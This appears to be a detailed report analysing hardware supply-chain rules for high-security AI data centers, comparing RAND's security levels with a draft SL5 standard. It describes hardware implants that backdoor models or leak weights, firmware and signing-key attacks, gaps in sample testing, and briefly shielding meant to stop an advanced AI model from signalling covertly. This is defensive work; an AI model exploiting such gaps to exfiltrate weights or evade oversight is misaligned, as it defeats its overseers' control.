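# Trusted-supply requirements proposed for high-security AI data centers

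## What a trusted-supply requirement is and which hardware it covers

A trusted-supply requirement is a rule that a data center may install hardware only from suppliers that pass a stated trustworthiness test. The rules discussed here are for high-security AI data centers, which are built to protect AI systems against the most capable state attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organization RAND, defines five security levels for AI developers and includes limits on hardware suppliers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed draft controls for the highest level. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency,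 begins the computing side of that work and leaves the supply chain to a separate effort.

All of these proposals face the same problem, which is that a data center can have armed guards, screened staff and no internet connection and still run on a server that someone altered before delivery. A hardware implant is a malicious change to a chip, board, cable or device, made before it reaches its user. An attacker can also tamper with firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that runs before and beneath the operating system. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), an implant in an AI chip could corrupt a model, add a hidden backdoor to it, or extract information.

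### What an attacker would want

RAND set out to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, while processing a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model cost less than half a cent. This gap makes theft attractive. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief who runs the model also escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away the model's built-in refusals.

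RAND's study covers only theft, but *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also warns of sabotage against AI systems that support military, industrial or infrastructure projects. Thiergart and colleagues likewise want to protect the integrity and availability of AI systems as well as their secrecy. They are mainly concerned with a company close to automating AI research, where a rival state might want either to acquire that capability or to stop anyone else from having it.

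Theft and sabotage require different implants. A thief has to get data out of the building, which means terabytes in the case of model weights, but a saboteur's implant may not need to communicate with the outside. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes such an attack, in which a dishonest factory or design supplier alters a chip so that its arithmetic circuits wear out early. The chip passes its tests after manufacture but starts to make errors during later use. Cutting the data center off from outside networks would do little to prevent this.

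### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the resources behind a single operation, and defines a security level (SL1 to SL5) for defending against each class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, reprints the definitions and keeps the scale.

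| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
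| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

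RAND defines SL1 to SL4 by what a system "can likely" stop, but SL5 only by what someone could plausibly claim it stops, which is a weaker assurance. RAND also estimates that the leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most.

Trusted hardware matters mainly against attackers at the upper end of this scale. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought nearly any attacker could attempt a feasible attack through the software supply chain, because AI developers build on open-source code that anyone can try to poison. They judged hardware attacks much harder for OC1 and OC2. Such attacks require physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a lasting presence on the ground, all of which an intelligence service may have.

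### One AI server, from design to repair

An AI server holds several accelerators, which are specialized processors that do the arithmetic of training and running models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. The server also contains ordinary processors, memory, storage, network equipment and a small computer that manages the other components.

An AI chip starts with a designer. Nvidia is the best known, and Epoch AI, a research organization, also lists Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. According to *ATTRITION* (2022), a paper on detecting malicious circuits, engineers describe the circuit in a specialized language, sometimes add ready-made blocks from other companies, and use software tools to turn the description into a physical layout. Most makers of these tools, including Cadence and Synopsys, are American, according to Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply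 Chain*. *Evil from Within* (2023), a study of implants that put backdoors in AI models, identifies four parties who could change the design before production: the designer, a vendor of ready-made blocks, someone who intercepts the files between companies, and the manufacturer.

Most chip designers do not own a factory, so they send the layout to a foundry, usually in Taiwan. Someone at the foundry could add or alter circuitry. *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (2024) explains that this stage worries researchers because owners usually cannot patch a flaw in a finished chip as they would a flaw in software.

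Epoch AI estimates that foundries made the main logic chips for 2025's AI processors about 16 weeks before shipment. An attacker at that stage is handicapped because they usually do not know which model a given chip will run. *Evil from Within* therefore concludes that planting a backdoor in a model through hardware takes at least two separate attacks, one on the hardware and another later. A saboteur who only wants chips to fail could skip the second attack.

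Memory comes from other manufacturers. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit in the same package as the processor and hold the model's weights while it runs. Thiergart and colleagues single out this memory and the computing cores as needing protection against tampering, because data there is unencrypted during computation. An implant in the memory, or in the logic that controls it, would be right beside the weights that RAND wants to protect.

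A packaging company then joins the processor and memory into one part, about eight weeks before shipment by Epoch AI's estimate, and the part is tested. An attacker at this stage could swap a component, add one, or pass a part that should have failed. Researchers differ on whether to treat this stage as a threat. *ATTRITION* assumes that the design house and the testing and packaging facility are honest and only the foundry is hostile. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023), which covers an experimental type of chip, includes design tools, testing and distribution among the possible points of attack. These are research assumptions, and neither paper measured how honest the firms are.

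A trusted-supply rule that covered only AI accelerators would leave out other parts and building equipment that an attacker could tamper with. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes how packaged chips are assembled into finished accelerators. Electronics manufacturers, often working under contract, mount these on circuit boards with power regulators, network chips and connectors, and then fit the boards into racks with cables, switches and cooling. This stage involves many more suppliers, and many of the parts are cheap and ordinary. Nevo gives the example of a $180 USB cable, sold openly, that contains a hidden device and gives an attacker remote control of the computer it plugs into. IAPS defines a hardware supply-chain attack as tampering with hardware or infrastructure, such as cables, cooling or power systems, before installation.

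A server needs firmware to start, and many of its parts carry their own. These include the accelerators, network cards, drives and baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators control the server remotely even when its operating system is off. The program that starts the main processor is also firmware. Chip designers, board makers and server vendors write different pieces, and the assembler usually installs them. Anyone in that chain could substitute an altered version, as could anyone who later controls the updates. Nevo said in 2024 that GPU firmware usually goes unaudited, unlike much other firmware. After delivery, the owner can still replace the firmware, but not the circuits.

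During shipping, hardware passes through freight companies, warehouses, distributors and customs agents, any of whom might open a crate or swap its contents. In principle, buyers can guard against this with provenance, the documented record of who made, handled and shipped a component. But these records help only if the buyer knows which components are in the machine. Nevo roughly estimates that an organization has never heard of about 98% of the components in its computing infrastructure.

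When the server arrives, the operator's staff and outside contractors unpack, cable and configure it, which creates another chance for someone to attach or replace something. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so spare parts, and perhaps the vendor's technicians, keep arriving for as long as the site runs. A supplier check made only during construction would miss every part that arrives later.

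### Four tests of a trusted supplier

By now the server has passed through perhaps a dozen companies, and each step may have happened in a different country. A buyer who calls these companies "trusted" can mean at least four things.

One test is where the work was done. IAPS calls hardware and components from China especially risky and wants governments to move the supply of key parts to "more trusted locations", though it concedes that products made elsewhere may also be susceptible. A buyer can often establish the place of origin from documents. But a server's parts come from many places, and a rule about final assembly doesn't cover the foundry or the maker of the power supplies.

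A buyer can instead ask who owns the maker, or which government can compel it. The two usually go together, but a government can have power over a company it doesn't own. Nevo describes Chinese regulations that require any researcher or organization with a footprint in China to report the software and hardware vulnerabilities it finds to the government, which he says passes them to its offensive hacking units. A duty to disclose flaws falls short of an order to install an implant, but a state that learns of a flaw before the owner does may not need an implant. The concern applies to other countries too. RAND warned that weights will be significantly harder to protect in any country whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets within its borders.

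Under the process test, the buyer assesses how the supplier controls its work. Thiergart and colleagues rely on it heavily. They call for lists of qualified manufacturers, continuous assessment of suppliers against a security baseline, and the same requirements for subcontractors further down the chain. A careful supplier can pass wherever its factory is located. The test's weakness is that a well-placed intelligence officer inside the factory may follow every procedure the buyer checks.

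Verification, finally, means checking the finished part rather than the supplier. Thiergart and colleagues also include this, in the form of physical inspection, counterfeit detection and tamper detection. Another form is attestation, in which a device produces a cryptographic report that proves its identity and the firmware it runs. Verifying everything would remove the need to trust anyone, but that is hard to do in practice. The 2023 memristor survey describes chip implants as designed to be difficult to find through circuit tests, optical inspection or measurement of a chip's emissions, and attestation covers the firmware without showing whether the underlying circuit contains malicious changes.

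These tests can give different results for the same machine. Suppose a US company designs a server and a Japanese firm, which also has an engineering office in Shanghai, assembles it at its plant in Malaysia. The server fails a rule that requires American manufacture but passes one that only excludes Chinese manufacture, unless parts such as the cables were made in China. It passes the ownership test because Japan is a US ally, but it may fail the compulsion test because the Shanghai office could bring the firm under Chinese reporting rules. The result of the process test depends on whether the plant screens its workers, seals its shipments and holds its subcontractors to the same terms. Verification might confirm every piece of firmware in the server but leave the inside of its chips unverified.

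None of these answers is wrong, so a requirement that specifies only a "trusted supplier" leaves the hard choice between them to the purchaser. RAND's phrase for acceptable hardware providers at SL5, "an extremely reliable source", would fit any of the four.

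## What RAND's security levels ask of hardware suppliers

The phrase "an extremely reliable source" comes from a summary table in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. An appendix gives a fuller version of each rule, and the fuller version of the rule on hardware providers changes who has to be reliable. Each security level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. SL1 has no rule on hardware suppliers and only requires a check on the reputation of important software.

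| Level | Label in RAND's summary tables | What RAND adds in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | "Review of vendor and supplier security" | The security team reviews all new vendors and suppliers, whose standards must meet the organization's own requirements |
| SL3 | "Security-minded hardware sourcing" | Servers, employee devices and peripherals come from providers that a review has found "relatively secure" |
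| SL3 | "Supply chain security is commensurate with the organization's security" | The rule covers any provider whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material |
| SL4 | Hardware "must undergo source-code auditing and be validated as secure" | RAND singles out network cards and GPUs as "a particularly large gap" |
| SL5 | "Strong limitations on hardware providers" | Outside hardware needs continuous vetting and a recommendation from highly reliable sources |
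| SL5 | "Formal hardware verification of key components" | The rule covers components that are critical for the security of the weights |

RAND relies on the vendor's reputation and practices at SL2 and SL3, adds an examination of the hardware itself at SL4, and tightens both at SL5. None of these requirements depends on where a part was made.

### SL2 and SL3: reviewing the vendor

At SL2, a security team would review a server vendor before the first order, perhaps by asking how the vendor protects its network and who can change its firmware. RAND leaves the depth of this review to the buyer. It mentions reviews only for new vendors and doesn't address those vendors' own suppliers. RAND accepts a standard cloud provider's data center as physically secure at this level, so a developer could rent computing power and own few servers. That developer would review the cloud company, which would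 choose the servers.

At SL3, RAND tells buyers to avoid companies facing allegations of espionage or of undermining security, and gives "reputable and independent" companies as an example of acceptable providers. A buyer could apply this test quickly, using news reports and ownership records, but would have to decide which allegations count. RAND doesn't say whether an unproven accusation by a rival government is enough to rule out a vendor.

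The test also misses a supplier that hides its loyalties well. RAND's list of past attacks includes the case of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought. They gained classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. A customer looking for reputable and independent suppliers might well have approved Crypto AG.

The other SL3 rule requires any provider that might have access to sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. A chip designer probably falls under this rule, since its firmware runs next to the weights, and so does a contractor who repairs servers. A company that makes power supplies probably doesn't. Yet RAND sums up SL3 by saying that the organization monitors and secures "the full supply chain", including the air conditioners. That is a far larger task than either rule describes, because a single server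 may pass through a dozen companies.

To explain why it mentions air conditioners, RAND cites the breach of the retailer Target, in which attackers got into the company's network through its heating and cooling system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. A buyer can guard against this kind of attack by controlling what the equipment connects to. RAND also asks for this at SL3, where every device on the network, including printers and thermostats, must comply with the organization's security policies and hold only the credentials it needs. For simple equipment, these controls may improve security more than a review of the manufacturer would.

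### SL4: auditing the hardware

At SL4, a supplier's good reputation is no longer enough, and someone has to examine the hardware. RAND doesn't say whether "source-code auditing" refers to a device's firmware or to a chip's circuit description. A firmware audit could find a backdoor in the code but would reveal nothing about the circuits. Auditing the circuit description would require access to some of the chip designer's most valuable trade secrets, and the foundry could still have made a chip that differs from that description. RAND also doesn't say who performs the audit or what counts as "validated as secure".

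The SL4 rule clearly covers AI accelerators, since RAND names GPUs as part of the gap. RAND also lists GPUs, other machine-learning hardware and the electric wiring in the walls as possible targets for supply-chain attacks. A developer that applied the rule strictly in 2024 would have had trouble finding any accelerator that passed.

RAND also requires traffic between the protected system and the outside world to go through simple, specialized chips that can't run arbitrary code, rather than general-purpose hardware. This gives an attacker less to exploit, but it adds another supplier whose products sit where stolen weights would have to pass.

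SL4 would also change maintenance, because third parties may never enter the protected setup, which can be an entire data center. The operator's own staff, rather than a vendor's technicians, would have to replace failed parts. Hardware fails often in large AI data centers, so this would be a lot of work.

At SL4, RAND requires all software to meet the third level of SLSA, an outside specification for documenting how software was built. RAND warns that this is "far from a guarantee", because SLSA doesn't rule out malicious code inserted by the provider. RAND names no comparable scheme for the origin of hardware.

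### SL5: limiting the providers

In RAND's summary table, SL5 requires an organization to use only hardware developed by itself or by "an extremely reliable source". In the appendix, a reliable source must instead recommend the maker, and RAND gives the example of the national security community providing "a short list of highly trusted providers". An AI developer could decide for itself that Nvidia is reliable under the table's wording, but under the appendix's it would need the judgment of someone well informed about suppliers. The appendix's test is harder to meet but probably better, because a private company has little chance of learning that a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone in a factory.

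This leaves the difficult decision to whoever writes the list. RAND doesn't name an agency, set criteria for inclusion or say whether such a list exists. Its study covers measures that AI organizations can take themselves and excludes government action. But if the list is to come from the national security community, developers can't meet the rule without government help. RAND also doesn't discuss what a developer should do if no large accelerator maker qualifies. The developer would then have to design its own accelerators or give up on SL5.

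The rule exempts hardware "developed internally", but a developer that designs its own chip will usually still rely on an outside foundry. Read literally, the rule would admit such a chip without any vetting of the foundry, the memory maker or the packaging company, though RAND presumably didn't intend this.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design behaves as specified. RAND wants such proofs for components that are critical to protecting the weights, including the specialized chips at the boundary of the protected system. These chips suit formal verification because RAND wants them to be very simple. An accelerator is far more complex, and RAND doesn't say whether it counts as a critical component, although the weights pass through it during every computation. A proof about the design also can't show that the foundry followed it. RAND also wants physical inspections,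 for example weekly, to look for drill holes, unauthorized devices and replaced cables. These might catch a swapped cable but not altered circuitry inside a chip.

SL5 also calls for eight independent security layers, up from four at SL4 and two at SL3. By RAND's definition, each layer should hold even if an attacker has completely undermined all the others. Layers that depend on processors from one supplier could fail together if that supplier were compromised, so meeting the requirement seems to take several suppliers. RAND doesn't draw this conclusion, and needing several suppliers would be hard to reconcile with a short list of trusted providers.

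RAND's provider limits appear to apply to the machines that hold the weights, even though RAND lists them under "Security of Network and Other (Nonweight) Sensitive Assets". The SL5 rule covers "any hardware", and the SL3 rule explicitly includes servers. RAND puts all its rules labeled "supply chain" under this heading, starting with the software check at SL1. It doesn't explain the placement, but says that it organized the categories for readability. RAND probably grouped these rules with other organization-wide controls, such as passwords and software updates, because a supplier can affect the whole organization.

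### How RAND assigned measures to levels

RAND based the levels mainly on interviews. It lists 32 experts in its methodology but gives the number as 31 in its conclusion. The 32 were six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry, 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such organizations, and two experts on insider threats. More than half had worked for the kind of organization that would have to carry out the measures. RAND didn't recruit a separate group of experts on chip manufacturing or hardware supply chains, though some interviewees may have had that experience.

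The researchers first compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had carried it out, if several experts vouched for cases that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each attacker class against an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance that a single operation succeeds, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. RAND describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

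RAND then used the scores to help decide which security level each defense belonged in. A defense against a vector went into the lowest level whose attacker class scored above 1. For example, if an attack scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, the defense against it would start at SL4. RAND didn't apply this rule strictly and adjusted the lists through further rounds of consultation, partly to make sure that the defenses overlapped.

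This rule treats an attack with a 15% chance of success as infeasible, but ten independent attempts at such an attack would succeed at least once about 80% of the time. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, but its scores describe only one operation. The rule could therefore place a defense one level too high when many groups in the same class are likely to try the attack.

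For hardware, the bigger problem is how broad the categories are. RAND has only three supply-chain vectors: the services and equipment that an organization uses, the outside code that it builds on, and vendors with access to its information. The first covers GPUs and USB devices, but also operating systems, printers and office chat software. Readers can't tell from its score whether the experts were worried about an altered accelerator or a hacked chat program. The method therefore gives no separate estimate for hardware implants, and it can't establish that limits on accelerator makers belong at SL5 rather than SL4.

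The method can show only that a group of well-informed people, after several rounds of discussion, thought measures of this kind necessary against attackers of a given strength. It can't show that the measures would work, because the study didn't test them against an attacker. RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects them to need corrections. Irregular, the company run by study co-author Dan Lahav, describes them as "preliminary" in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its short summary of the study.

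RAND chose its measures only to stop theft, so a government worried mainly about sabotage might need stricter supplier rules, or might need RAND's rules to start at a lower security level.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more security and others slightly less. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. RAND reports that some experts thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every class of attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

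If SL3 is enough, a developer needs only reputable vendors and reasonable checks, and the audits and short supplier lists of the higher levels are largely wasted money. If nothing can seriously hinder an OC5 operation, even a perfect list of suppliers wouldn't deliver the protection SL5 is meant to provide, although it might still help against the far more common OC4 operations. The SL5 provider limits make sense only under a position between these two. RAND takes such a position but doesn't report how many experts shared it.

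The experts also gave widely varying answers about the feasibility of supply-chain attacks, physical break-ins and human spying, but agreed much more about ordinary hacking. RAND notes that the more contested attacks are studied less often by academics or are limited to fewer attackers. An expert's view may therefore depend on classified work that outsiders can't check. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

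The experts agreed more about which measures to include at each level than about which matter most, so the inclusion of provider limits at SL5 doesn't show that they considered those limits especially valuable. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would greatly reduce productivity or collaboration or would harm the organization's culture. RAND names one particular point of dispute, limits on how many people can access the weights, and doesn't mention the supplier rules in that discussion.

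Confidential computing, which RAND includes at SL4, makes the choice of chip supplier more important. It protects data during use by processing it inside a sealed-off part of the chip. The owner of the weights therefore has to rely less on the operating system and the data center's administrators, and more on the company that built the protected area into the chip. RAND includes the measure because of an "overwhelming consensus" among the experts, but notes that it was not ready for production in mid-2024 and that the versions then available for GPUs didn't protect against physical attacks.

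### What RAND has published since 2024

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. RAND had left out measures that needed novel research, so it thought the remaining work was mostly development. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported at the time that some measures could take five years. One example was hardware that keeps weights encrypted but can still decrypt them for processing.

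The available estimates suggest that AI companies were well short of SL5. They don't publish their levels, but in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. If that guess was right, most had not yet reached the level at which RAND requires hardware audits.

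In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published Nevo's proposal for a national program to reach SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues borrowed RAND's term for their draft standard.

In July 2026, RAND published a framework by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that applies the same approach to research ideas, with 44 attack vectors and five cumulative levels. RAND describes it as "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so it also does not specify which suppliers a buyer should accept.

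RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a more direct update published in August, proposes SL5 facilities that only run finished models and says that operators could build them today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses one-way data links, and relies on formal proofs for the most sensitive components. The report came from the RAND center that Nevo now directs, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026).

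This partly overturns the 2024 statement. At that time, RAND expected developers to train models on a completely isolated network and identified running models for customers as the part that needed more research. The new design allows models to be run for customers, but with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. The design doesn't cover training. RAND also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so its claim of feasibility rests on a design that hasn't yet been turned into a working site.

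## What the draft Security Level 5 standard asks of hardware suppliers

RAND didn't specify who should audit a supplier's hardware or what would count as proof that it is secure. Version 0.1 of the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, from March 2026, goes into more detail. It is designed to defend against state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion, the same limit as RAND's OC5. Thiergart and colleagues want AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

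Members of the SL5 Task Force, a project of a US nonprofit, wrote the draft standard. The task force's participants include decision-makers at AI labs, data center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. They know what is practical, but some work for companies that would have to meet the rules. The group had about 40 members in May 2025, when Thiergart described it in her talk *Security*. More than 100 specialists have since contributed, according to *Guy*, a profile of one of the draft's authors by the research training program MATS.

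The Task Force wants a developer to be able to put SL5 into effect within three to six months of deciding to. Nobody could design and manufacture a new chip in that time, so the developer would need suitable accelerators before deciding.

### Additions to an existing catalog

The draft is a control overlay, a set of additions and changes that adapt NIST's SP 800-53 catalog of security controls to one kind of system. SP 800-53 groups its controls into families such as supply chain (SR) and acquisition (SA). A control's code gives its family and number, and a second number in parentheses marks an enhancement, so SR-3(1) is the first enhancement of the third supply-chain control.

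NIST leaves blanks in many controls for each organization to fill in. The overlay by Thiergart and colleagues fills some of these blanks and adds guidance. For example, NIST's control SC-29 tells organizations to use diverse technologies for the components they choose. The overlay applies this to the devices that encrypt traffic between facilities, and requires the traffic to pass through at least two of them in a row, from different suppliers, so a backdoor in one would not be enough to expose it. Operators fill in any blanks the overlay leaves open.

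The draft has 43 controls in 10 families, and 22 of the controls concern hardware or its suppliers. It is far from complete, as RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls for SL3 alone. Thiergart and colleagues cover only measures that need years of preparation, and plan to add the rest by building on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information.

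An earlier *SL5 Control Catalog* started from the same Defense Department standard and let users add security assumptions, such as distrust of construction firms. None of its four optional assumptions covered distrust of chip makers, though two were still placeholders.

### Security features inside the accelerator

The draft's strictest hardware rules apply to accelerators in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the network for systems that need direct access to the model weights. Thiergart and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the host, the server that contains the accelerator, so the accelerator has to protect the weights by itself.

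| Control | What the accelerator must do | How this goes beyond NIST's text | Evidence for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| IA-3 | Prove its identity and firmware before exchanging data, without relying on the host | NIST leaves the choice of devices open | Signed attestation reports |
| SC-8(1) | Encrypt data on the links between chips | NIST doesn't mention these links | None named |
| SC-28(3) | Keep its keys in a secure element that the host can't reach | NIST lets the operator choose the safeguard | None named |
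| SC-49 | Block the host from memory that holds sensitive data | NIST leaves open which parts to separate | Tests on a sample |
| SI-7(9) | Check its own startup process | NIST leaves the choice of components open | Stored startup measurements |
| SI-7(10) | Reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed | NIST leaves the components and methods open | Tests on a sample |
| SI-7(15) | Run only signed code, including the small programs that make up a workload | NIST leaves the choice of code open | Tamper-evident logs of attestation checks |
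| SR-9 | Resist or detect tampering wherever data is unencrypted | NIST requires only a general tamper-protection program | None named |

Signed code may not be enough, because an attacker who controls the host could run harmless operations in an order that leaks data. The draft suggests that the accelerator's firmware accept operations only in an approved sequence, or that the operator combine many operations into larger programs and check each program for leaks.

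Under SA-4, the operator must write the features in the table into its purchase contracts. NIST requires contracts to include security requirements but doesn't say which ones. The designer has to build the features in before tapeout, when the finished layout goes to the foundry, so a buyer has to approach the designer while the chip is still at the architecture stage. A large customer might be able to influence the design at that point, but a smaller developer that buys finished accelerators has to rely on someone else having asked for the same features.

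SA-4 also requires shielded racks for systems that process protected models. The shielding must weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. It is meant to keep spies from reading these signals and to keep an advanced AI model from using them to communicate secretly. It would also make it harder for an implant inside the rack to send data out by radio.

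SR-5(2) requires the operator to test a sample of the accelerators on delivery, before accepting them. NIST already calls for an assessment at this point, and the draft specifies three tests: whether the host can read protected memory, whether attestation produces valid proofs, and whether the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would catch a missing or broken security feature, but probably not an implant that left all three features working and stayed dormant until triggered.

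Like the confidential computing in RAND's SL4, these features shift trust from the rest of the server to the accelerator's manufacturer. For firmware, the draft mentions only the manufacturer's signature, so someone who stole the signing key could sign malicious firmware that the accelerators would accept. The draft's example of an identity key is one set during manufacturing. Someone at the factory who copied these keys might be able to make a fake accelerator that passes attestation.

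SR-9(1) covers tampering at the factory. NIST's version calls for anti-tamper technologies throughout a product's life, and the draft makes chip providers responsible for them during design, manufacturing and integration. The draft acknowledges that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other security mechanism, but it doesn't specify which technologies a provider should use or what evidence the operator should see. All the features in the table depend on this control, so the lack of detail is probably the draft's most serious weakness on hardware.

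### What comes from NIST's supply-chain guide

Fourteen of the 22 controls belong to the acquisition and supply-chain families. For ten of these, the draft tells operators to apply NIST's guide SP 800-161, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022). The draft usually adds only a sentence or two of its own, often a summary of the guide.

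| Control | What NIST's catalog requires | What the draft adds | Records for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-11 | Developers test their products and fix flaws | Checks for counterfeits, component origins, settings and physical changes | Test plans and results |
| SA-17 | Developers supply a security design | Component choices that allow for several suppliers | Design documents |
| SA-20 | Custom development of critical components | The means to keep maintaining these components | Source code, build scripts and tests |
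| SA-21 | Screening of outside developers | A sensitivity level for each developer's staff | Names of authorized staff |
| SR-3(1) | Diverse sources for chosen components | Extra safeguards where the market offers too few suppliers | None named |
| SR-3(3) | The same controls in subcontractors' contracts | Checks on suppliers further up the chain | Contracts |
| SR-6 | Supplier reviews as often as the operator chooses | Continuous assessment of all suppliers against the same criteria | Written assessments |
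| SR-10 | Inspection for tampering | X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards | None named |
| SR-11 | An anti-counterfeiting policy | Lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers | The lists and any counterfeit reports |
| SR-13 | Nothing, as this control is not in the catalog | An inventory of all suppliers and their risk levels | The inventory |

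Like the chip features, these controls need an early start. The operator has to assess a supplier and agree on terms before signing a contract, and the supplier then has to negotiate the same terms with its subcontractors. Screening a chip designer's engineers is useful only if it happens before they work on the chip. The draft doesn't estimate how long any of this would take.

In places the draft is stricter than the guide. NIST's updated text (2025) limits the SR-13 inventory to direct suppliers that may present a cybersecurity risk, while Thiergart and colleagues want it to cover "all suppliers". They reprint NIST's narrower wording just above this guidance, so an operator could reasonably ask which applies. The difference is large, because an inventory of direct suppliers might list the company that assembled a server but not the makers of its memory or cables.

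The draft's inspection rule also goes further than NIST's SR-10, which tells organizations to inspect critical components for tampering but doesn't name any methods. The draft adds X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, but doesn't specify how many units to inspect or what result should lead to rejection. NIST warns that such testing can take significant resources and recommends prioritizing components by how critical they are. The draft also leaves the operator to set those priorities.

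NIST's guide also tells organizations to document the provenance of systems and components, under control SR-4. The draft omits SR-4, and none of its 43 controls requires a hardware bill of materials, which lists a product's components and their makers. Operators must verify where components came from when they test them, but the draft doesn't specify which records to use. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, so a later version may fill this gap.

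None of the SL5 additions excludes a country or a company. Ownership and nationality come up only in the explanations that the draft reprints from NIST's catalog, where supplier reviews cover foreign ownership, control or influence, and the screening of developers can consider citizenship. Since each operator sets its own criteria, one could reject a Chinese-owned cable maker and another accept it, and both could claim to have followed the draft.

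The draft also differs from RAND, which prefers a short list of trusted providers. The draft favors several sources for critical components where possible, so that one compromised supplier can't undermine the whole system. But using more suppliers also gives an attacker more companies to infiltrate, which matters most if a single bad part is enough to do harm. Two encryptors in series avoid this problem because the attacker would have to defeat both, but accelerators from two suppliers would not if each handled the weights by itself.

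### One rack from order to installation

An AI developer that wants to install a rack of 72 accelerators in a Weight Enclave in 2029 first has to talk to a chip designer, probably years earlier, and get the required security features into the design and the contract. If the designer refuses, the developer can look for another or pay for a custom chip, which SA-20 provides for when the supply-chain risk of a critical component is unacceptable.

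Before ordering, the developer assesses the chip designer, the rack assembler, and the makers of the rack's memory, network equipment and power supplies. It lists each supplier in its inventory and rates how critical it is. The contract with the assembler holds subcontractors to the same security terms, and the developer also looks into the subcontractors' own suppliers. A supplier several steps back in the chain may have little reason to answer the developer's questions, especially if the rack accounts for a tiny part of its sales.

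The developer also assigns a sensitivity level to the chip designer's relevant staff. The Task Force's framework has five levels, with stricter screening at the higher ones. Thiergart and colleagues base the background form on the one the US government uses for security clearances, but a private company can use only sources it may lawfully access. If the designer has engineers in several countries, the available records and privacy laws will differ by country.

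During production, the chip provider applies any anti-tamper measures it has agreed to and puts identity and firmware-checking keys into each accelerator. The developer isn't present and relies on the provider's account of this work.

When the finished rack arrives, the developer checks its parts for counterfeits, X-rays the critical ones and tests a sample of accelerators. The draft doesn't set a sample size. If an attacker had altered one of the rack's 72 accelerators and the developer tested 8, the sample would have an 11% chance of including the altered one, which might still pass. Testing all 72 would improve the chance of catching a swapped or faulty part, but not an implant that behaves normally during the tests.

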